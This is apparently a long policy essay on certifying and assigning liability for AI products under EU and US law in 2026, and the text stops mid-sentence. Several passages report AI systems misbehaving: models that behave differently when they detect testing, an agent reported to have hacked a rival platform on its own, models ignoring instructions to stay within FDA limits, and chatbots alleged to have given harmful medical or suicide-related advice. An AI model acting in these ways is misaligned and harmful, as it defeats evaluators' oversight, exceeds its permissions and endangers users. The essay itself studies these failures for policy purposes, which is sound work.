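The EU has extended the right to sue over defective products to cover software. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on a phone or on a distant server. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

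Suppose the man with chest pain uses a certified triage app, which tells him to stay at home, and he has a heart attack. He has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If he makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence such as its test results. The court presumes that the app was defective if the company refuses, or if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his heart attack, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. It also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a safety update.

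The company cannot defend itself just by showing its certificate. Compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement itself made the product defective. But the directive does not list notified bodies among those liable, so victims in another case like PIP could still sue the certifier only under national law.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. A job applicant rejected by biased hiring software also has no claim under the directive, although anti-discrimination law may help.

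The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that a company was at fault, and withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new law in an October debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

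### Whether compliance should protect the maker

A patient whose hospital runs certified software on her brain scan can't protect herself by refusing the risk, because the hospital and the certifier have decided for her. If they are wrong, she bears the injury. People who lose the power to refuse a risk should in fairness have a remedy when the experts who decided for them make a mistake. A remedy also gives firms and certifiers a reason to keep looking for faults after certification.

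Firms reply that they did what the experts required. The majority in Riegel's case gave the best argument for this view, which is that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped, while a regulator weighs both. If stroke software catches 88 of every 100 blockages, the 12 patients it misses can sue, but a jury never sees the other 88. If each of the 12 could win just by showing that the software missed a blockage, a company might withdraw software that saves far more people than it harms. Juries in different states could also demand incompatible designs.

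That argument holds only if someone independent weighed the risk that caused the harm, had honest information about it, and assessed the version that the patient encountered. Premarket approval may meet these conditions, but self-assessment under the AI Act does not. A compliance defence based on self-assessment would let a company defeat other people's claims by signing its own declaration. PIP had certificates for its implants throughout the fraud. A maker also usually learns of new dangers before its regulator does, as the Court recognised in Levine's case.

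The law can protect firms from lawsuits and still compensate injured people. Since 1986, American law has barred most design claims against vaccine makers, but people injured by vaccines can be paid from a fund without proving a defect. The fund is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A similar fund could compensate the 12 stroke patients without declaring useful software defective, though a flat tax would give a company little reason to reduce that number to ten. For independently reviewed products, it would be defensible to combine a fund with the right to sue over concealment or broken rules. A company that certifies itself gives the public too little in return to deserve the same protection.

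### Whether labels raise trust too far

A certifier's mistake does more damage if people rely on the label for things it does not cover. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees said a label could ease worries about privacy but did less for worries about how well the AI worked.

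Later results conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and cites an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no effect. This may be because a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and adds little when people already trust it or strongly distrust it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) tested a stronger guarantee, mathematical proof that an investment program follows its rules. The proof did little to increase the trust people reported, but it may have affected how much money they handed over, an effect that surveys measuring only trust could miss.

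The wording of a label can also suggest more than the assessment supports. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that called car AI either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements about particular driving scenarios, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent. No safety test measures benevolence, so this is a small sign of unwarranted trust. To show that labels cause overtrust, researchers would have to put the same label on accurate and inaccurate systems and test whether people still notice the difference.

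### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most chatbots have no safety certificate, so American courts are dealing with harm from them case by case. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and Google after his death. In May 2025 the judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

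*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 suits filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Such a deception claim can succeed without proof that a chatbot is legally a product, but it mostly addresses false statements and may not work against a company that promised little.

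Private plaintiffs rely more on defective design and negligence. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four of the October suits with other lawyers, after a dozen earlier ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California has combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a July suit in which a man with bipolar disorder says that OpenAI's GPT-4o model encouraged his manic thinking. In another case, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

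Two of the suits concern medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a Florida pastor says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If he had used a certified triage tool, a court could compare its performance with the tested limit for missed emergencies. A general assistant has no such limit, so the court would have to decide for itself how safe the assistant's medical answers should be.

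## Why certification by use fails for general-purpose AI

Regulators could spare the courts that task by certifying general assistants before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions such a system depends on. A drug regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it. Established methods measure the risks, outsiders can see whether the firm has run its tests, and the state can stop anyone who sells without permission. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell found that advanced AI met these conditions poorly. They added that this could change, and in part it has.

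### The conditions for approval in 2026

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A general assistant is harder to treat as one fixed product because it consists of a language model, the company's hidden instructions to it, and usually some filters and search tools. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA counts changes to any of these parts among the ways a generative AI device can evolve.

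Carpenter and Ezell asked how far someone could alter a model before it counted as a new one. The European Commission has since answered this for one legal purpose. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large enough. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as a third of the computing power used for the original. This threshold is clear, but computing power is a poor guide to behaviour, because a company could use far less of it to retrain a model so that it no longer tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

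Capable models have spread well beyond the well-known firms that build the largest ones. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compared commercial models with ones that people can download and run on their own machines. When the models graded diagnostic answers, the downloadable gpt-oss-120b had a median error of zero against the consensus of human experts, the same as GPT-5.1. A clinic or a hobbyist can run such a model without its developer knowing.

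Drug regulators also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have standard ways to measure the damage. AI evaluators can measure some risks well, such as how often a model misdiagnoses a written case, but they can only test for harms that someone has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this limitation to bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

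US officials now see less of AI developers' testing, because President Biden's order requiring developers to report test results is no longer in force. Banks face much closer scrutiny, with more than 60,000 bank examiners employed by US government agencies in 2022. Even when officials observe an AI test, the results can mislead them, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

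Enforcement looks stronger than it did, at least against large American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the government held back in 2026. Training a very large model also requires data centres that officials can find. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Withholding a model is also less secure than withholding a drug that failed its trials, because few people would want to steal the drug, while anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy and run it.

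A regulator could therefore find and stop the main developers, but it would still struggle to specify what it had approved and for which risks. Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of large samples and well-defined risks was perhaps the most important obstacle. They were writing about catastrophes, for which no large samples exist. Missed heart attacks are common enough to test for, but large samples don't solve the problem in that case either.

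### What a clean test record guarantees

Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant *n* questions drawn at random from a defined kind of use and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers, the bound is about one in a thousand.

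This holds only for questions like those in the test. Let *q* be the share of real use that lies outside it. The tests put no limit on the failure rate there, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which every such answer is dangerous. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes:

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

Suppose a general-purpose AI product passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but 5 per cent of its use falls outside what the tests cover. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate in the covered uses is at most about 0.1 per cent. The tests set no limit on failures in the other uses, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1 per cent.

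| Clean tests | All use resembles the tests | 1% of use lies outside | 5% of use lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

If all use resembles the tests, passing ten times as many tests cuts the guaranteed maximum rate of dangerous answers to a tenth. If 5 per cent of use is unlike the tests, going from 3,000 tests to 30,000 lowers that maximum by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To guarantee no more than one dangerous answer in 200 after 3,000 clean tests, the evaluator would have to show that at most 0.4 per cent of use is unlike the tests.

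The worst case is pessimistic, since no assistant fails at everything its evaluators left out. If an assistant gave dangerous answers to 2 per cent of the untested questions, the overall bound in the main example would be about 0.2 per cent, which many people would accept. But the 2 per cent is a guess until someone tests those uses, and evaluators can't test uses they haven't thought of.

A hospital can keep *q* small for stroke software because the program accepts one type of scan and the hospital knows which scanners it owns. For a general assistant, *q* is unknown and changes whenever people find a new use. It may be large even within a familiar subject. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, with no change in meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.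 A question that looks to a person like one in the test may therefore lie outside what the test covered.

### Certifying a publicly chosen failure rate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed making the acceptable failure rate a public decision. Before anyone tests the product, a competent authority would set the highest failure rate it will tolerate (δ) and the range of inputs over which the product has to meet it (ε). The AI Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, whereas this scheme would put on record a number that people affected by the product could contest.

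The test does not require access to the model's inner workings. It takes a sample of inputs that the model classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to each, and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer after each change. It uses the spread of those scores to estimate how often such a change would cause an error. It then averages the estimates across inputs and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality. The product passes if the result is no higher than δ.

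Levy and Perl use a car's emergency braking system as an example. They take δ from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, and divide it among known hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They weight each hazard by how often the car will encounter it.

This kind of test cannot practically verify a limit that strict. Reducing the margin of error to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples under the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality. Even the simpler calculation, which assumes that no test fails, requires 4.6 billion tests. Levy and Perl also report a check on a language model, in which the method estimated the model's robustness at 94.44 per cent and an exhaustive count found 94.61 per cent. The estimate is close, but the gap is more than a million times larger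 than one in a billion. Looser limits are practical to test. For example, about 600 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than one in 200.

The proposal would suit a tool with one job, such as chest pain triage, better than a general assistant, because the guarantee covers only inputs within ε. Levy and Perl want a monitor to detect when a car has left that range, so that the car can fall back on a safe manoeuvre such as stopping. An assistant could similarly refuse to answer, but it might fail to recognise that a question is out of range. The method also assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, which language models' scores often don't when the input contains typing errors. One suggested remedy is to narrow the range of inputs until the assumption holds, but a developer who did that thoroughly would end up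 with a certified product that was no longer general-purpose.

### Models told to stay within the FDA's limits

A simpler way to limit an assistant to permitted uses is to instruct it to stay within them. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on the 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore not give specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in an emergency.

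Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties. The first was about preventive care. The second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from someone who claimed to be "just an intern" and not to know what to do. The researchers ran each request five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of answers that amounted to the work of a medical device.

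| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Neither the rules nor the examples kept the models within the limits. The preventive care result makes Llama-3 look slightly more compliant than it was, because in a few runs the model began to give forbidden advice and then replaced the text with a refusal.

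A model can break the FDA's limits and still give good advice. GPT-4 told people to call the emergency services, start resuscitation, or give naloxone for an overdose, all of which an ordinary bystander should do. A model that followed its instructions would have withheld that advice. Other suggestions, such as intubation or clot-dissolving drugs, were suitable only for trained staff. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own examples seem to contradict this. Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, although aspirin treats neither.

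The experiment covered two models that are now old, and better instructions might have been more effective. Other kinds of tests on newer models do not suggest more restraint. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive generations of models on medical questions and images. According to EMARKETER, the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26 per cent in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2025, not counting answers that only advised the user to see a doctor. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok gave no warnings when asked to interpret medical images.

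Professionals use these products too. According to a figure cited in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, 72 per cent of physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2026, much of it through consumer tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no CE mark as medical devices.

### Disclaimers of medical purpose

Medical device law depends on intended use, so a maker can often keep a product outside review by saying it is not for medicine. According to Weissman and colleagues, such disclaimers are why the FDA does not regulate most language models.

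OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. People can upload their medical records, and the company says the product will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. In its announcement, OpenAI also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA could disregard that statement. The agency may infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. The essay also argues that if nothing stops people from using ChatGPT Health for diagnosis, the company has designed it to allow that.

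The argument is persuasive for a product that has "health" in its name and reads medical records. It goes too far for general assistants, because every company that sells one knows that people ask it about symptoms. If that knowledge were enough to make a product a medical device, the FDA would have to review assistants that also write wedding speeches and fix spreadsheets. But if companies could avoid review with a disclaimer, the FDA would review none of these products, however many people rely on their medical answers.

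*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating models that act like therapists as medical devices, whatever their makers say about them. That closes the loophole for therapy, where the behaviour is fairly easy to recognise. But a regulator would still have to decide how much of an assistant's conversation must resemble therapy before the rule applies.

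The EU has also started to distrust disclaimers. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its instructions, advertising and technical documents must also describe the intended use. If a system has several potential uses, the provider must describe them all, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. A tool advertised for hiring would therefore still count as high-risk if its terms banned that use. For an assistant that answers almost any question, a list of uses will be either endless or too vague to test against.

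### Prompts, tools and updates

A company can adapt a general model to one medical task and seek certification for that task alone. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) shows how easily even this product can go beyond its stated use. Its hypothetical example is a tool that helps family doctors decide which patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray for signs of cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. Both requests are reasonable, and the tool answers both. The second answer makes it a product for patients with any lung disease, even though nobody has changed the software. A conventional cancer detector would have prevented this because it has no way to accept the second question.

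Other companies also change products after the original developer has finished with them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that such changes can move a system into a higher risk category. It also warns that the intended purpose is harder to identify for general-purpose systems and for agentic systems, or agents, which take actions towards a goal instead of only answering.

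*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of a model is divided along the supply chain. The developer knows many of the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model may have less expertise and little access to what the developer found. The user knows the task but may never hear of the weaknesses. None of them could fill in a complete application for certification.

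Connecting a model to tools makes it harder to certify. Reed and colleagues explain that the user of an agent sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which can include calling on other AI systems, making payments or dealing with outside websites. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. Certifying each part separately would not certify the whole. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, about 2 per cent of tasks will include a failure. This figure excludes faults that arise only when the parts interact.

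The EU's draft guidelines would treat linked systems as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* quotes a passage that extends this to agents whose linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The rule would stop a company from splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking modules. It helps less when an agent combines tools on its own to meet a goal a user has just typed in, because no provider intended that combination.

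A test result may no longer be valid after a model is updated. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found that language models gave varying answers to identical questions about cancer cases. It concludes that a hospital would have to lock the version it uses and revalidate it periodically, because behaviour changes with each release. A change control plan can cover updates that a device maker designs itself. But many makers will build on someone else's model, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into such models among the risks the FDA has identified. A device maker may learn of a change in the underlying model only when its product's answers change.

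### Article 25 and the ordinary user

The EU AI Act handles changes of purpose by moving legal responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has the provider's duties but must cooperate and supply information. *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* expressly includes changing the purpose of "a general-purpose AI system".

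Certification by use is sensible for a software company that uses a general model to build a product that ranks job applicants. The company chose the product's purpose, can test it on real job applications, and can charge enough to pay for the assessment.

The rule is much harsher on a café owner who pastes 40 job applications into a general assistant and asks for the best five. She is using the system for business and has arguably changed its purpose to one on the high-risk list. If so, from December 2027 she will need a quality management system, technical documentation and a signed declaration of conformity for a product whose training data she has never seen. Under Article 25, the original provider does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. She could therefore have these duties without the information she needs to fulfil them.

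The man with chest pain is not a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person who uses an AI system. The definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, leaves out anyone who uses a system for "a personal non-professional activity". Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party", but it would be odd to read those words as covering him. If typing a question altered the system's intended purpose, he would have to carry out a conformity assessment before asking about his symptoms. The provider specifies that purpose, and his question does not alter it.

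On the sensible reading, nobody becomes the provider of a triage system when he asks his question, because the developer has not offered one and he has not built one. A company that sold him an app for this purpose would have to prove that it was safe, but the developer of an assistant that gives him the same answer does not. The developer still has duties under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, but they do not include testing how the assistant answers questions about chest pain.

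### Drugs, computers and electricity

A defender of certification can fairly ask why AI should be treated differently from drugs, computers and electricity. These also have uses that nobody could list in advance, and society regulates them without much philosophical difficulty.

Regulators certify a drug for one disease, and doctors also prescribe it for others. Part of the safety evidence still applies, because the same dose strains the liver about as much whichever disease it treats. Doctors, who can be sued for prescribing badly, judge much of the remaining risk. Evaluators can infer much less about how an AI assistant will perform on one subject from its record on another, and people can use it without a professional's approval.

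Computer manufacturers show that their hardware will not electrocute its owner, catch fire or interfere with radio signals, but nobody certifies a computer for everything it might do. Regulators deal with the dangerous uses separately, when someone writes software for them. In aviation, as Levy and Perl describe, engineers decide how critical each function of an aircraft is and set a failure rate for it before certifying the software. The United Kingdom takes a similar approach to self-driving vehicles, with what Reed and colleagues call, in effect, a driving test. Certification by use works in these cases because someone has to write a program for a particular purpose, and a regulator can hold that person or company to it. A general-purpose assistant can be put to a new use without anyone writing a program for it. A man with chest pain can use it for triage just by describing his symptoms,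 and no programmer has made a claim about that use that a regulator could check.

Electricity can power almost anything, but its direct dangers, mainly shock and fire, are few and are the same whether it runs a toaster or a ventilator. Electricians install the wiring to a standard, appliance makers certify their own products, and a circuit breaker cuts the supply when the current gets too high, whatever the current is used for. A filter for AI-generated text has no such quantity to measure. A dangerously wrong answer about chest pain can be as short and polite as a correct one, so telling them apart requires understanding the subject.

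A regulator can check a general technology for the dangers that all its uses share and leave the rest to whoever applies it to a particular job, so the technology need not be certified for every use. Much of the AI industry already works this way. For example, a company that builds a triage product on a general model and sells it to hospitals has stated a purpose, and a certifier can test the product against it. Certification by use fails when people use a general assistant directly, because there is no company or professional in between to choose the use and answer for it.

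Where professionals do stand between an AI product and the person it affects, they are reluctant to take on the role that doctors play for drugs. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for the model itself, which a doctor cannot inspect. But the makers do not see the patient, and when a doctor asks the tool a question that nobody has tested, only the doctor is in a position to notice that it is untested.

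## Certifying the model or its developer instead of the use

Regulators can examine a general assistant's underlying model and its developer even when they cannot list the assistant's uses. EU law sets duties for general-purpose models. The United States has no comparable statute, but in 2026 its government inspected some models before release, forced one company to withdraw two of them, and got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors.

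### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models whatever people use them for. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models are among the most capable.

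The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that arise from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also classify smaller models as posing systemic risk.

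Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests its model against those limits, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also use independent evaluators, unless its model is comparable to one with an established safety record or it searches for qualified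 evaluators and finds none.

The developer therefore sets the acceptable level of risk, much as the seller of hiring software does, but in this case the people exposed may never have dealt with the company. The AI Office can challenge a lenient limit, which is a better check than a company's own signature. However, no legislator has said what chance of helping someone build a biological weapon is tolerable.

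Signing the Code is voluntary. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them in some other way. The European Parliament's research service reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission describes the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but the Commission can disagree without having to overturn a presumption in the company's favour.

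The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the EU can require tests and act against a model after release, but it has no gate before release, because a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

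### What the tests leave to the user

The model receives no certificate, notified body's signature or CE mark for having met these duties. Even a CE mark would mean little to someone asking about his health. If a model passes every test that its developer runs under the Code, the man with chest pain may infer that it is unlikely to help a stranger build a weapon, but he learns nothing about how often it misses a heart attack. A provider could in principle treat widespread bad medical advice as a systemic risk, since the Act's definition mentions public health. But such advice is not among the four named dangers, and no rule obliges the provider to count missed emergencies.

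A model can also do badly on these tests and well on his question. Skill at finding flaws in software is a reason to withhold a model, but a model with that skill may also be better at medicine than the older one that remains on sale. If a regulator withdraws it, people who used it for medical questions lose it because of a danger unrelated to their use. That may still be the right decision, but the reason for it is other people's safety, not theirs.

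### American reviews and withdrawals in 2026

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also concerns the model rather than its uses, but covers only hacking. Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency decides from classified tests which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public usually gets the model after those partners do, so its wait can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes.

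The scheme is voluntary, so its coverage is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also points out that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

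Ten days after signing the order, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but the public as a whole lost access. The models returned on 1 July.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

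Analysts with quite different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created one, but argues that the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access, and decides when the public may have a model. OpenAI may have agreed to wait, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, also describes the voluntary programme as preapproval in practice. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay to GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case.

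The Center for American Progress calls the withdrawal a stark contradiction of the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer is narrow. It only bars reading the section on frontier models as authorising a licensing requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included export control. The government could therefore take a model off the market without breaking the letter of its promise, so the clause gives developers weak protection.

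The American arrangement differs from ordinary licensing in that a developer that refuses an early review breaks no published rule, and officials don't have to decide on every model. But the arrangement gives officials much of a licensing agency's power without the usual limits.

| | FDA drug approval | EU rules for systemic-risk models | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the criteria? | Yes, in statute and guidance | Mostly, though developers set their own risk limits | No. The threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished |
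| Can the public see the reasons for a decision? | Largely, for approved drugs | In part. Developers' full safety reports stay confidential | Rarely, and only if officials or companies choose to explain |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, through a hearing and the courts | Yes, to the EU courts | The June order gives no right of appeal |

Some of the secrecy may be justified, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills to look for. But officials could keep the tests secret and still say which kinds of ability they test for, who makes the decision, and how long it may take. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.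 *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

The missing reasons matter especially in Anthropic's case because the company had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February. The withdrawal may have been retaliation, or it may have been a justified emergency measure, since the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. People outside the government cannot tell which. Raz's standard requires an authority to be knowable, so by that standard this is a defect even if the decision was correct.

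The third problem is that companies have few ways to appeal. The June order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could try to challenge an export control in court, but Congress has exempted most such decisions from the statute that firms usually use to sue federal agencies. The company could still bring a constitutional claim, for instance that the government was punishing it for its speech, but such claims are slow, and a delay of a few weeks can end before a judge rules.

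A statute could repair much of this. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit scheme without one, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Congress would have to say which models need permission and what officials must find before refusing it. The Center for American Progress wants the government to have the power to restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created a useful framework and should have been mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemns the June withdrawal as arbitrary, but reports that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

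### Auditing the company

A model may change every few months, so some proposals would certify its developer instead. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor reads a company's records and interviews its staff to find out whether it has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting faults, and whether people follow them. Because the certificate covers how the company works, it stays valid when the company updates a model, whereas a test of the old version might no longer apply. But a company with good procedures can still release a bad product, and auditors can approve procedures that the company is secretly ignoring, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP.

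The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, asks for more than procedures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

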